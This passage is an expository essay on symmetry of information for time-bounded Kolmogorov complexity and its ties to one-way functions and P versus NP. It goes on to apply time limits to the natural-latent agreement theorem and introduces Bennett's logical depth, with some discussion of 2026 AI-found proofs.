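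The derivation also shows that one-way permutations could not exist if symmetry of information held in polynomial time with an error of O(log n). K^t(x|y) would then be at most about 1,000 − 1,000 + O(log n), so a short, fast program would recover x from y, and an attacker could guess that program.

### Between one-way functions and P versus NP

In 1993 Longpré and Mocas showed that if one-way functions exist, symmetry of information fails in polynomial time. They asked whether the converse also holds, so that symmetry would follow if there were no one-way functions. In 1995 Longpré and Watanabe extended the argument to any function that is fast to compute, including functions that send many inputs to the same output. They also proved that if P equals NP, symmetry holds in polynomial time.

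Roughly, P = NP would help because the proof searches for programs, and a proposed program can be checked by running it for t steps. We can replace x's position on the list with a fingerprint of x, a few bits computed from x that no other partner of y is likely to share. Finding a partner of y with this fingerprint is then a problem whose solutions are fast to check, so it would be fast to solve if P equalled NP.

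Together, these theorems show that symmetry fails for K^t with a polynomial limit if one-way functions exist, and that P differs from NP if symmetry fails. A proof that symmetry fails would therefore also prove that P differs from NP, so it is no surprise that nobody has found one. Some theorists have instead shown that symmetry fails in imaginary settings where every program can consult an extra source of answers.

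In 2022 Hirahara, and separately Goldberg and Kabanets, showed that if symmetry of information fails for K^t, then NP is hard on average as well as in the worst case. This means that for some problems with checkable solutions, there is a fast way to generate instances such that no fast algorithm does well on the typical one. Hu and colleagues note that nobody has yet found a computational statement exactly equivalent to the standard worst-case form of symmetry of information for K^t.

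### An exact equivalence for typical pairs

Hirahara and colleagues answered Longpré and Mocas's question in 2023 by changing the rule so that programs can use randomness and the rule has to hold only for most pairs of strings that a fast process generates.

Their measure, pK^t(x), is the number of bits needed to describe x in time t when the writer and the reader share a long random string. More exactly, it is the smallest k such that, for at least two thirds of all t-bit strings w, some program of at most k bits prints x within t steps when given w. Under a standard assumption about replacing randomness with deterministic computation, pK^t is close to K^t if t is allowed to increase polynomially.

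The theorem concerns samplers, fast randomized programs that output pairs (x, y). It says that there are no one-way functions if and only if, for every sampler, the inequality

pK^t(x, y) ≥ pK^t(y) + pK^t(x|y) − log t

holds for nearly all the pairs it produces, whenever t is a large enough polynomial. (The exact statement rules out even functions that are one-way at only infinitely many input lengths.) So if symmetry fails for a noticeable share of the pairs from even one sampler, that is enough to build one-way functions, and with them pseudorandom generators, private-key encryption and digital signatures.

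Probabilities suggest why the absence of one-way functions restores symmetry. If P is the sampler's distribution, then

log(1/P(x, y)) = log(1/P(y)) + log(1/P(x|y)).

For most pairs, the left side is not much more than K(x, y), because short programs are too few to cover much of the distribution. On the right side, y has a fast description of about log(1/P(y)) bits, by a theorem that needs no assumption. If x also had a fast description of about log(1/P(x|y)) bits given y, the total length of the two descriptions would be not much more than K(x, y), and symmetry would follow.

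This last step is called conditional coding. In the permutation example P(x|y) is 1, so by the formula x should need no further description given y, which would require inverting f. Hirahara and colleagues prove that conditional coding holds for typical pairs exactly when one-way functions do not exist. Someone who can invert fast functions can work back from y to random choices that might have made the sampler produce it, and so find which strings x go with y.

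A second theorem in the same paper compares fast descriptions with unlimited ones directly. It uses rK^t(x), the length of the shortest randomized program that prints x within t steps with a probability of at least two thirds, and it allows quasi-polynomial time, meaning 2 to the power of some fixed power of log n. Suppose no fast function is one-way against attackers with that much time. Then for nearly all pairs from any sampler,

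rK^p(x|y) ≤ K(x|y) + log p,

where p is a quasi-polynomial time limit. The excess, log p, is only a power of log n. If that power is the square, it comes to about 100 bits for strings of 1,000 bits.

Without one-way functions, a time limit would hardly lengthen the description of a typical sample, and it would not make the description hard to find. Watanabe had asked whether an algorithm could efficiently find the short program whose existence the symmetry rule implies. Hirahara and colleagues show that if the rule holds on average in this setting, a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm given x and y can output a nearly shortest program that produces x from y. The guarantee covers typical outputs of fast processes, but a rare string may still have a short description that takes an enormous time to run.

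It matters that x and y come from the same sampler. When y = f(x), whoever made the pair already knows a solution to the puzzle y. Suppose instead that one process picks y, and x is then drawn from a second process's distribution conditioned on that y. Hirahara and colleagues prove that conditional coding for such mixed pairs is equivalent to NP being easy on average. Such coding could therefore fail in a world with no one-way functions, where people can generate hard puzzles but not together with their answers.

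### Levin complexity: failure without assumptions

For Levin complexity, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, Ronneburger proved in 2004 that symmetry fails. His result needs no unproved assumption. Hu and colleagues describe its main ingredient, a brute-force construction of an n-bit string whose Levin complexity is about n, in roughly 2^n steps. From that ingredient, the failure can be derived directly from the definitions:

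1. Run every program shorter than n bits, giving a program of length ℓ exactly 2^(n−ℓ) steps. There are 2^ℓ programs of each length ℓ, so each length takes 2^n steps and the whole search takes n × 2^n.
2. Fewer than 2^n programs have run, so at least one n-bit string has not appeared. Let y be the first such string. Every program for y either has at least n bits or needs more time than it got, so Kt(y) ≥ n.
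3. Repeat the search with y as an input to every program, and let x be the first n-bit string that does not appear. Then Kt(x|y) ≥ n.
4. A single short program can carry out both searches and print both strings, in about 2n × 2^n steps. Hence Kt(x, y) ≤ n + O(log n).

For n = 1,000, the two searches together take about 2^1,011 steps. The total for the pair is therefore about 1,011 bits for time, plus a little for the code and overhead, while the separate descriptions total at least 2,000 bits. This is because running two long computations in a row takes only twice as long as running one, which adds a single bit to the logarithm of the time, but with separate descriptions the full logarithm is counted twice.

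With the one-way permutation, anyone could make the pair quickly, and only inverting the permutation was slow. This pair takes 2^1,011 steps to make, so no sampler will ever produce it, and cryptographers cannot use it.

Hu, Manor and Oliveira extended the failure to randomized programs in February 2026. Randomized Levin complexity, rKt(x), is the lowest sum of program length and the logarithm of running time among randomized programs that print x with probability at least two thirds. The brute-force search no longer works for this measure because a randomized search can only estimate how often each program succeeds. A program that succeeds almost exactly two thirds of the time may pass in one run and fail in the next. Different runs may then pick different "first" strings, so the search does not describe any particular string.

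Their proof instead assumes that symmetry holds, with an error of at most some power of log n, and reaches a contradiction:

1. Take a nearly optimal program for x and treat it as a string. By symmetry, it has a very short description given x, so one can generate a manageable list of candidate programs from x.
2. Testing a candidate could take too long. But symmetry also implies that some nearly optimal program for x runs fairly fast. To show this, they split x into halves, prove that at least one half has a fast program, and repeat the argument on the other half, which takes at most log n rounds.
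3. Testing all the candidates therefore gives a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm that estimates rKt(x) closely for every x.
4. Oliveira had proved in 2019 that no such algorithm exists. None can even tell strings of very low randomized Levin complexity from strings of almost the highest possible.

So for every constant c, there are infinitely many lengths n with strings x and y for which rKt(y) + rKt(x|y) exceeds rKt(x, y) by more than (log n)^c. The paper also proves a converse to steps 1 to 3, so symmetry for rKt is essentially equivalent to being able to estimate rKt. The rule may still hold with a larger error, such as the square root of n. If every description may also use a string w of any length, the gap grows in proportion to n.

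### Why a logarithmic failure is not enough

Hu and colleagues also prove a failure for pairs that a sampler can produce, which brings their result closer to cryptography. For every constant C there is a sampler whose pairs satisfy

rKt(x|y) ≥ rKt(x, y) − rKt(y) + C log n

with a probability of at least one over some power of n, for infinitely many n. The same holds for the version of Levin complexity with a shared random string. For that version, Hirahara, Lu and Oliveira had shown in 2024 that one-way functions exist if and only if symmetry fails on average by an amount that outgrows every multiple of log n.

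The two statements differ in the order of the choices. Hu and colleagues fix C first and then choose a sampler, which may be slower for larger C. To get one-way functions, a single sampler has to work for every C.

If an attacker lacks only C log n bits of the information needed to get from y to x, there are n^C ways to fill them in, so a single random guess is right with probability 1 in n^C, which is not negligible. With n = 1,000 and C = 3, the attacker lacks about 30 bits and can try every possibility in about a billion guesses. If the shortfall were (log n)² bits instead, it would be about 100 bits, and trying every possibility would take around 10^30 guesses. For any fixed C, n^C is a polynomial in n, while 2^((log n)²) eventually exceeds every polynomial.

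The unconditional results therefore stop just short of the threshold at which they would imply cryptography.

| Measure | Does symmetry hold? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| K, no time limit | yes, with error O(log n) | proved |
| Exponential time or polynomial memory | yes, with larger limits for the separate descriptions | proved |
| K^t, polynomial t | no, if one-way functions exist; yes, if P = NP | both implications proved, neither condition settled |
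| pK^t, typical pairs from samplers | yes, exactly when there are no one-way functions | equivalence proved, answer unknown |
| Levin complexity, Kt | no, by about n bits | proved |
| Randomized Levin complexity, rKt | no, by more than any power of log n | proved |
| rKt, pairs from samplers | no, by C log n bits for each C | proved; one-way functions would need more |

### P versus NP and one-way functions in December 2026

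The polynomial-time entries in the table depend on questions that have no publicly known answer. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics, now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. He believes that P differs from NP but does not expect to live to see a proof, "by man or machine". Such a proof would have to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, and he sees no good approach to that.

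Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, had reached nearly the opposite view a week earlier. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". He based this on a series of AI proofs that certain computations need many steps. In one of them, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. Aaronson had not expected proving any lower bound above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

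According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof on 23 November that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic analogue of P versus NP. The result concerns the permanent of a matrix, which is a sum like the determinant but with every sign positive. Circuits that add and multiply can compute the determinant with polynomially many operations. Anthropic proved that, for the permanent of an n × n matrix, such circuits need at least about n^((log n)^(1/3)) operations, up to constants in the exponent. This is more than any polynomial but far less than the roughly 2^n operations of the best known method.

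These results weaken Fortnow's argument from the lack of good approaches, since theorists had also lacked a way to prove such a bound for matrix multiplication. They do not directly help with one-way functions, because a bound on circuits that only add and multiply does not cover an attacker's program, which can inspect and rearrange individual bits. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would leave open whether symmetry of information fails for K^t, because the failure is known to imply P ≠ NP but the converse is not known.

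No one has proved that one-way functions exist, so the case for them rests on specific functions that people have tried and failed to invert. Recent news about these functions is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in deployed cryptography but have not published their methods. On 30 November, Anthropic separately published results on lattice problems, the basis of much post-quantum encryption. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) points out that the new attack needs a quantum computer of "astronomical proportions" and applies only to lattices with a special structure. It does not improve the known attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes. Goldwasser, who won a Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, concludes from present evidence that those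 foundations are not crumbling.

### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known assumption about hard problems, was refuted in 2026. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for n variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each mention three of them. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts. The hypothesis allowed for faster methods but said that the time must still grow like 2^(δn) for some fixed δ above zero.

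OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had refuted this. A day later, Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a refutation that an internal Claude model had found independently on 16 October, without human input. In 2^o(n), the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. The algorithm also counts the solutions, which is harder than finding one. Anthropic has formalized the result in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

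The hypothesis would have implied that P differs from NP, but its failure does not imply that they are equal. Leslie Goldberg of the University of Oxford said in Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026) that the result has no direct impact on P versus NP. Many published lower bounds on algorithms assumed the hypothesis and are no longer supported, but the theorems on symmetry of information did not depend on it.

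A function can be one-way even if it can be inverted in less than exponential time, because the definition only rules out polynomial-time algorithms. An inversion algorithm that takes 2^√n steps refutes an exponential lower bound, but for n = 1,000,000 it still takes 2^1,000 steps, while n³ is only 10^18. Cryptographers have long worked with functions of this kind. The best known classical method for factoring large numbers has taken less than exponential time for decades, and cryptographers have responded by using larger numbers.

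Translating a problem into 3-SAT also makes it bigger. To invert a function f this way, one introduces a variable for each elementary operation in computing f, as well as for each input bit. If f has 1,000 input bits and takes a million operations, the formula has about a million variables. An algorithm that takes 2^√N steps on N variables then needs about 2^1,000 steps, which is no better than trying every input of f.

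The refutation does rule out one-way functions that take a number of operations proportional to n to compute but 2^(δn) steps to invert. When a function f can be computed that quickly, the translation makes the problem only a constant factor larger, so the new algorithms invert f in 2^o(n) steps. The equivalence of Hirahara and colleagues does not need functions that hard to invert.

The new algorithms may also make no difference for inputs of any size people use. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that its algorithm amounts to exhaustive search for every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

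A proof that P equals NP could have the same drawback. Fortnow notes that the algorithm might be too slow to use, and the cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Basu and Sabin that almost all cryptography would then be breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice. Symmetry of information would hold in polynomial time, by Longpré and Watanabe's theorem, but someone with a 1,000-bit y = f(x) might have no practical way to recover x.

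## Which parts of the agreement theorem survive a time limit

If one-way functions exist, symmetry of information fails in polynomial time, so one step in the proof of the program version of the agreement theorem no longer holds. The proof of the probabilistic version uses only the chain rule for entropy, which holds regardless of the agents' speed, but it shows only that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists. If Alice's latent is s and Bob's is f(s) for a one-way permutation f, that function is the inverse of f, which Bob cannot compute efficiently. He needs efficient translation, a way to compute Alice's latent from his own in polynomial time.

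Kosoy has a related objection to the natural abstraction programme as a whole. Its claim is that very different minds learn the same abstractions, so Kosoy thinks it should study learning itself and work out which abstractions a mind can learn with limited data and computing power. Wentworth and Lorell say that natural latents ensure translatability "in principle", and do not claim to have done this work.

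One reply is that agents need abstractions because their computing is limited. An agent with unlimited computing could simulate every molecule of a gas and never need its temperature. A limited agent has to summarise, and a natural latent is a small summary that keeps all the information one part of the gas contains about another. This explains why a limited agent would want natural latents, but it doesn't show that the agent can find them, or that two agents who have found them can translate between their latents.

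The definitions are enough to settle several cases. The results below are derived from them and are not published theorems. The closest published work is about pairs of strings, or sampling in general, rather than latents.

### Two forms of redundancy

In the program version, a latent Λ′ is redundant if it is part of a nearly shortest description of each observable xi. The proof then shows that a short program can compute Λ′ from xi. Without time limits the converse also holds, as long as Λ′ is itself in compressed form:

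K(Λ′) + K(xi|Λ′) ≤ K(xi, Λ′) + δ ≤ K(xi) + K(Λ′|xi) + 2δ,

where δ stands for logarithmic errors. If K(Λ′|xi) is small, describing xi by way of Λ′ costs hardly more than describing it directly. An unlimited agent therefore has no reason to distinguish a latent that helps produce the data from a latent that it can read off the data.

Both directions of the theorem rely on the hard half of symmetry of information, and a single pair of strings is a counterexample to both when programs must run in polynomial time. Let s be 1,000 random bits, and let f be a one-way permutation that every program can use without its code counting toward the program's length.

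| Observable | Latent | Part of a shortest fast description? | Fast to compute from the observable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(s) | s | yes | no |
| s | f(s) | no | yes |

These strings break symmetry of information. In the first row, s is a shortest fast description of f(s), but recovering s from f(s) requires inverting f. In the second row, f(s) is easy to compute from s, but describing s through f(s) can take 2,000 bits instead of 1,000.

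For agents with limited time, the two forms of redundancy are different conditions. A latent is *readable* from an observable if a fast program can compute it from that observable. Much of the theorem still holds for readable latents, but isomorphism fails for latents that are merely part of shortest descriptions.

### Equally short descriptions with different latents

Let s be 1,000 random bits and let w = h(s), where h is a one-way permutation. A pseudorandom generator takes w as its seed, and we split its output into two observables, x1 and x2, of 5,000 bits each. We again don't count the code for h or the generator, and we also assume that different seeds always give different values of x1 and different values of x2.

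1. There are 2^1,000 possible seeds, and each gives a different x1. Far fewer programs than that are much shorter than 1,000 bits, so x1 nearly always takes about 1,000 bits to describe. The same goes for x2, and for the two together.
2. Given w and the number 1 or 2, a fast program prints the corresponding observable. The description has about 1,000 bits, so w is part of a shortest fast description of each observable, and also of both together. It satisfies mediation and the first form of redundancy.
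3. Given s, a fast program can compute w and then do the same. Since s is no longer than w, it also satisfies both conditions.
4. If the agreement theorem held in polynomial time, a short, fast program would compute s from w. An attacker could guess such a program and invert h, which is impossible for a one-way function.

Under a time limit, an agent can translate s into w quickly by computing h(s), but it cannot translate w back into s. Without the limit, it could try every s until h(s) equals w. The proof for unlimited agents therefore fails under a time limit at the step that recovers a latent from a single observable.

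There can be many such latents. If someone starts with s and applies h 99 times before running the generator, s and the 99 outputs of h are all latents of this kind. Each is easy to compute from any earlier one and infeasible to compute from any later one.

But agents who have only seen the data would not hold any of these latents, because the observables pass every fast test for randomness. For example, *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* (2009) points out that gzip, a common compression program, can rarely shorten pseudorandom strings.

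Fortnow outlines a theorem to the same effect in *Machine Learning and Complexity* (Computational Complexity, 2026). It covers models that can compute cumulative probabilities quickly and give every string at least a tiny probability. If such a model fits the generator's output at least as well as fair coin flips do, it is essentially a model of fair coin flips. Two learners who see only x1 and x2 will therefore both treat them as noise, and so will agree.

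The example thus concerns agents who got their latents some other way, for instance by producing the data. A simpler version leaves out the generator and makes both observables equal to w. The person who made the data may still describe it in terms of s, but a learner can read only w off the data. Both descriptions are as short as possible and fast to run.

### Translation by sampling

Readable latents allow efficient translation, as long as the other agent can sample. Suppose Bob's latent mediates between X1 and X2, and he can quickly sample X1 given any value λ of his latent. Suppose also that Alice's latent is readable from either observable. She can compute it as g1(X1) or g2(X2), and the two answers differ with small probability ε. Let her actual value be g2(X2).

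To translate, Bob draws a fresh sample X1* given λ and computes g1(X1*). This works for the following reasons:

1. Given λ, the sample X1* has the same distribution as the real X1, because that is how Bob drew it.
2. Given λ, X1* is independent of X2, because Bob used nothing but λ to draw it. By mediation, the real X1 is also independent of X2 given λ.
3. The pair (X1*, X2) therefore has the same joint distribution as (X1, X2). So g1(X1*) differs from g2(X2) exactly as often as g1(X1) does, with probability ε.

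The translation error equals the original disagreement rate, and the time needed is the time to draw one sample and read it. (If Alice computed her value from X1 instead, the error could be as high as 2ε, since Bob's answer and hers would each differ from g2(X2) with probability ε.)

In the example with two batches of coin flips, the medians differ about 1.8% of the time, by a normal approximation. Anyone who knows the bias can simulate 1,000 flips, take the majority, and match the second batch's median about 98.2% of the time. Repeating the simulation many times and taking the most common answer reduces the error to about 1.3%. Goldberg and colleagues' survey uses the same majority step to turn a randomised predictor into a nearly optimal deterministic one.

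Bob can translate his lump of lead into Alice's bias in the same way. He can simulate 500 throws and count the faces instead of working out the average over every possible throw. This typically gives each probability to within about 0.017. Simulating 500 throws may take considerable computation, but the amount doesn't grow exponentially with anything.

The bartender in *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* in effect draws such a sample when he mixes a new drink for the customer. Likewise, Bob doesn't need the code for g1 if he can give Alice his sample to read.

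The result tolerates errors in its assumptions. Suppose that mediation holds only approximately, so that X1 still carries ε_med bits about X2 for someone who knows Bob's latent. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound on how much two distributions can differ, the translation error is then at most

ε + √(0.35 × ε_med).

For ε_med = 0.01 bits, this adds at most 0.06. If Bob's sampler is also slightly inaccurate, the error grows by at most the total variation distance between the distribution of his samples and the correct distribution, which is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any event.

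The translation result holds even when mediation fails badly, as long as no fast test can distinguish the pair (X1*, X2) from the pair (X1, X2). Computing g1 on the first member and g2 on the second and comparing the answers is a fast test, so the error can change only negligibly. For example, the two halves of a pseudorandom string both depend on the seed, but a limited agent can do without any latent and sample X1* by flipping coins. The result then implies that any latent Alice can read from each half separately must be predictable from no information, and so must be nearly constant.

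If both agents' latents mediate, allow fast sampling and are readable from the observables, Alice can translate Bob's latent the same way Bob translates hers. Isomorphism therefore still holds in polynomial time for such latents.

### When fast sampling is possible

Agents with unlimited time can always sample from their models, so the original theorems need no condition about sampling. With limited time, an agent may have a model that can quickly sample the latent and observables together but is slow to sample the observables given a value of the latent. Suppose Bob's model picks a random s, sets his latent to f(s) and sets X1 to s. He can run this model quickly, but to sample X1 given a particular value of the latent, he would have to invert f, which may be slow.

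Fortnow describes a similar distinction between sampleable and computable distributions. A distribution is sampleable if a fast program can turn random bits into samples from it. It is computable if a fast program can find the total probability of all strings that come before a given one in alphabetical order. Every computable distribution is sampleable, but some sampleable distributions are probably not computable. Only computability gives a general way to sample the rest of a text given its beginning.

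According to Computational Complexity, neural networks that predict the next token, or piece of text, define computable distributions. This is why they can answer a question by treating it as the beginning of a text and sampling the rest. Such an agent automatically meets the sampling condition if its latent is written before the data. If the latent comes after the data, sampling the data given the latent may be as hard as inverting a one-way function.

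### What Alice can guarantee with limited time

The "only if" half of Wentworth and Lorell's translatability theorem is that Alice's guarantee requires redundancy. This half relies on Bob being free to use either X1 or X2 as his latent. Under a time limit, Bob may be unable to use X1, because he may not have time to sample X2 from it.

Let X1 = f(s) and X2 = s, and let Alice's latent be s.

1. Once s is known, both observables are fixed, so s mediates.
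2. Recovering s from X1 means inverting f, so s is not readable from X1.
3. Suppose Bob has any latent that mediates and lets him sample X2 quickly. X1 determines X2, and the two are independent given his latent, so X2 can take only one value for each value of his latent. Bob's sample must therefore be s.

Alice is certain that every such latent can be translated efficiently into hers, although hers is not readable from each observable. The "only if" half therefore fails if we replace "function" with "efficient translation" and "redundant" with "readable from each observable". Bob could still store X1 as a record, but he couldn't use it to sample X2 in reasonable time. This doesn't contradict Wentworth and Lorell, who assume that Bob faces no time limit.

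The positive result explains the example. In its proof, Bob runs g1 but nobody runs g2. The result holds as long as Bob can sample one observable and compute Alice's latent from it within the time limit, and the other observable determines the latent, however long it would take to compute.

Alice needs even less if Bob can sample both observables. Let a and b be two random strings, let X1 = (f(a), b) and X2 = (a, f(b)), and let Alice's latent be the pair (a, b). Each observable determines the whole pair, but X1 hides a and X2 hides b, so neither makes the pair readable. Bob can still sample both observables from his latent, then take b from X1 and a from X2.

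In the exact case, Alice's guarantee holds if each observable determines her latent and a fast program can compute it from both observables together. Each value of Bob's latent allows only one value of Alice's, so any pair of samples he draws will lead to it. The fast program is also necessary, because Bob might use the complete data (X1, X2) as his latent, which mediates and which he can "sample" from by copying. It is less clear whether each observable has to determine Alice's latent, because the original argument relied on choices that Bob may no longer have.

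A time limit makes some translations infeasible, but it also leaves fewer latents from which Alice's must be computable. In these examples, her guarantee is therefore easier to obtain than we would expect from efficient redundancy.

### Limited memory and unlimited time

If memory is limited but time is not, the probabilistic theorem still holds in full. Suppose Bob's model turns 1,000 random bits into a latent and a pair of observables. To sample X1 given λ, he can run the model on every setting of the random bits, count those that produce λ, pick one of them at random and run the model on it again. This takes only polynomial memory, since he can reuse the same workspace for each run. The same kind of search finds Alice's latent from X1, so both conditions for translation by sampling hold automatically.

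The program version survives with one extra term. Let KS^m(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x using at most m bits of memory, and let p be a description of xi that contains Λ′ and is within ε′ bits of the shortest possible under this limit. Symmetry of information holds for polynomial memory if the separate descriptions get a larger limit M. Ignoring small amounts of working memory, this gives

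KS^M(p|xi) ≤ ε′ + [KS^m(xi) − KS^M(xi)] + O(log n).

The term in brackets is the number of bits that the extra memory saves in describing xi. If this term is close to zero, a short program can recover Λ′ from xi, as it can when memory is unlimited. Each later use of the hard half in the proof adds a similar term. So for agents with limited memory, latents agree over observables whose shortest descriptions more memory would not shorten much.

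This is a weak defence of the theorem, because no real agent has limited memory and unlimited time. In the example above, Bob has to run his model about 10^301 times.

### If there are no one-way functions

The polynomial-time counterexamples all need a one-way function. Goldberg and colleagues warn that "we do not yet know which computational world we inhabit", so the case where one-way functions don't exist is also worth working out.

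When a model turns random bits into a latent λ and observables, an agent that wants to sample X1 given λ has to find random bits that lead to λ, which is an inversion problem. Goldberg and colleagues prove that a fast algorithm can do this, with an error as small as one over any chosen polynomial, if no auxiliary-input one-way functions exist. These are families of functions in which every attacker fails to invert some members, though different attackers may fail on different ones. They may exist even if ordinary one-way functions do not, so assuming there are none is stronger than assuming there are no ordinary one-way functions.

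Under this assumption, Bob can sample X1 from his latent whenever his model as a whole is fast. Alice's latent can also be read from X1 by sampling it given X1. If X1 leaves H bits of uncertainty about her latent, the sampled value is wrong with probability at most 0.69 × H. For example, if each observable leaves 0.01 bits, readings from the two observables disagree at most 1.4% of the time, apart from the small error of the sampling algorithm. Translation by sampling then works with that error rate. So the agreement theorem would hold in polynomial time for typical data if both models are fast and Bob either has the code of Alice's model or can hand her a sample.

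Alice and Bob's agreement on the observables matters here because the algorithm that reads Alice's latent from X1 succeeds on values of X1 that are typical under her model. If Bob's model produced different values, her algorithm might fail on them. Hirahara and colleagues studied mixed pairs of this kind, and handling them requires that NP be easy on average.

The names for the two cases, Pessiland and Heuristica, come from a paper by Russell Impagliazzo. In Pessiland, some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions. Agents who agree on their observables could translate typical latents there if auxiliary-input one-way functions don't exist either, but agents whose predictions differ might not be able to. In Heuristica, NP problems are easy on average and hard only in rare instances, so both kinds of agents could translate typical latents.

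Even in Heuristica, the program version wouldn't hold for every string. Symmetry of information would hold for all pairs if the separate descriptions got a larger polynomial time limit. Applying this to redundancy gives the same kind of bound as for limited memory, plus a term for the number of bits that the additional time saves in describing xi.

In *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) assume that time-limited complexity is easy to estimate and construct an algorithm whose running time depends on a similar difference. The algorithm solves problems in the polynomial hierarchy, a family that includes NP and harder problems. On an input x it takes roughly 2^d steps, where d is the number of bits by which the shortest fast description of x exceeds K(x). The programs that count as fast descriptions may look up answers to hard problems.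 For a typical random input, d is at most a small multiple of log n, so the algorithm is fast. But d may be large for the few inputs that have a short description only if it may run for a long time.

### Are natural environments cryptographic?

One objection to the counterexamples is that nothing in nature is encrypted. Cryptographers choose one-way functions because nobody can work back from the output to the input, whereas nobody chose the causes of weather or disease for that property. The existence of one-way functions means that some fast processes are hard to invert, but it doesn't imply that any particular natural process is.

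Some evidence supports this view. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be very difficult if the meanings of ordinary words were latents that a child could not feasibly recover from what it sees. Goldberg and colleagues note that standard cryptographic assumptions rule out efficient algorithms that learn every function with a small circuit, but don't rule out learning more restricted classes, and that machine learning algorithms succeed in practice without breaking any cryptography.

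The evidence from words is subject to a selection effect, however, because people have words only for the latents they managed to find and pass on. If the world also contained latents that nobody could read from the data, no language would have words for them, and children would learn vocabulary just as easily. The example of the babies therefore supports efficient translation for everyday concepts, but it is weak evidence about how much other structure exists.

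People have also added cryptography to their own environment. A website typically stores a scrambled version h(s) of each password s, and checks a login attempt by scrambling it and comparing the result with h(s). If h is a one-way permutation, the website and the user make the same predictions about which attempts will succeed. The user can compute the website's latent, h(s), from s, but the website cannot translate h(s) back into s, and the system's security depends on this.

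Another problem with the objection is that inversion can cause trouble just by being slow. Finzi and colleagues use cryptographic gaps in their proofs, but they think many smaller gaps in the computation required probably matter for machine learning. Suppose that a process takes a billion steps to run forwards, and that inverting it takes the square of that number. At a billion steps per second, running it takes one second and inverting it takes about 32 years. Cryptographers would not rely on such a function, because it can be inverted in polynomial time. But an agent that has to act this week cannot compute the cause from the effect, so another agent that already knows the cause will have a latent that the first one lacks.

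With a gap of this size, the slower agent could eventually catch up. Kosoy has informally conjectured an agreement theorem of this kind for a particular type of agent, whose beliefs become more refined in stages, for example as it gets more computing resources. The conjecture is that if two such agents have access to similar information, then for every stage one reaches, the other will reach a stage at least as refined. The conjecture doesn't limit how long that takes, and with a one-way function it could take exponentially long. Kosoy also notes that the agents would agree about what the world is like but might not have the same internal structure, so this agreement may not be enough for a theory of natural abstractions.

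## Logical depth and the choice between a short rule and a stored summary

Two agents may end up with different latents even when neither has to invert a function. The shortest description of some data may be a rule that takes decades to run. An agent without that much time has to store some of the rule's results, so its model contains a long table where an unlimited agent's model contains a short rule. This can happen whether or not one-way functions exist.

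### How long a short program has to run

Charles Bennett, a researcher at IBM, introduced logical depth to measure how much computing lies behind an object. The logical depth of a string x at significance level s is the running time of the fastest program for x that is less than s bits longer than the shortest one:

depth_s(x) = min { t : some program p prints x within t steps, and |p| < K(x) + s }.

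In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett treats the programs that print x as possible histories of x. A shorter program is a more plausible history, and a program's running time is the number of steps that history took.

The significance level is needed because the shortest program may be a fluke. Suppose a 300-bit program prints x in 2^60 steps and a 310-bit program prints it in 2^20. If only the shortest program counted, x would have a depth of 2^60. But ten coin flips would produce the ten extra bits about one time in a thousand, so x is weak evidence of a long computation. At significance level s = 20, its depth is only 2^20. *On the Computational Complexity of Determining Value* (2021) gives an example from the Game of Life, in which a pattern that emerges from a simple start after an exponentially long run seems valuable, but less so if a slightly more complex start leads to it quickly.

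*On the logical depth function* (2013) proves that, for some strings, raising the significance level s by a single bit lowers the depth by an amount that grows faster than any computable function. No choice of s avoids this problem for every string, so a statement about depth means little unless it gives s.

A million zeros are shallow, because a short loop prints them about as fast as any program could. A million coin flips are also shallow. Their shortest program is about a million bits long, and a program that stores and prints the flips is barely longer and very fast. Bennett's candidate for a deep string is the second million digits of π. They look random, and the obvious short program has to compute the first million digits before it can print them. Nobody had proved that no program of similar length is faster, and a modern computer can compute the digits in seconds, so they are at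 most moderately deep.

Some strings are provably much deeper. Suppose a randomly chosen program runs for up to 2^N steps. At most 2^(N/2) strings can have a chance of 2^(−N/2) or more of being printed, so some N-bit strings must have a lower chance. A short program can find the first of these by simulating every program for 2^N steps. For N = 10,000, no physical computer could carry out this search, and Bennett's argument gives the resulting string a depth of 2^10,000 steps at a significance of about 5,000 bits, minus the length of the short program.

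Depth also differs from age. An old rock's isotopes show when it solidified, but a computer could quickly simulate its uneventful ageing, so Bennett does not count it as deep. A fossil is deep because it is plausible only as a product of long evolution.

### The slow growth law

Bennett proved the slow growth law, under which a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability.

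Joining two programs is not enough to prove it, because the joined program may be far too long to count toward y's depth. Suppose one program prints x quickly, and a short, fast program F turns x into y. Together they print y quickly. But if x includes a million random bits that play no part in y, any program for x has to encode them all, while the shortest program for y may be tiny.

In *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth*, Bienvenu and Porter (2024) avoid this problem by considering every string that F turns into y. Let m(x) be the probability that a random program prints x, which is 2^−K(x) up to a constant factor, and let p(x) be the corresponding probability under a time limit. If m(x)/p(x) is 2^b, the time limit adds about b bits to the description of x.

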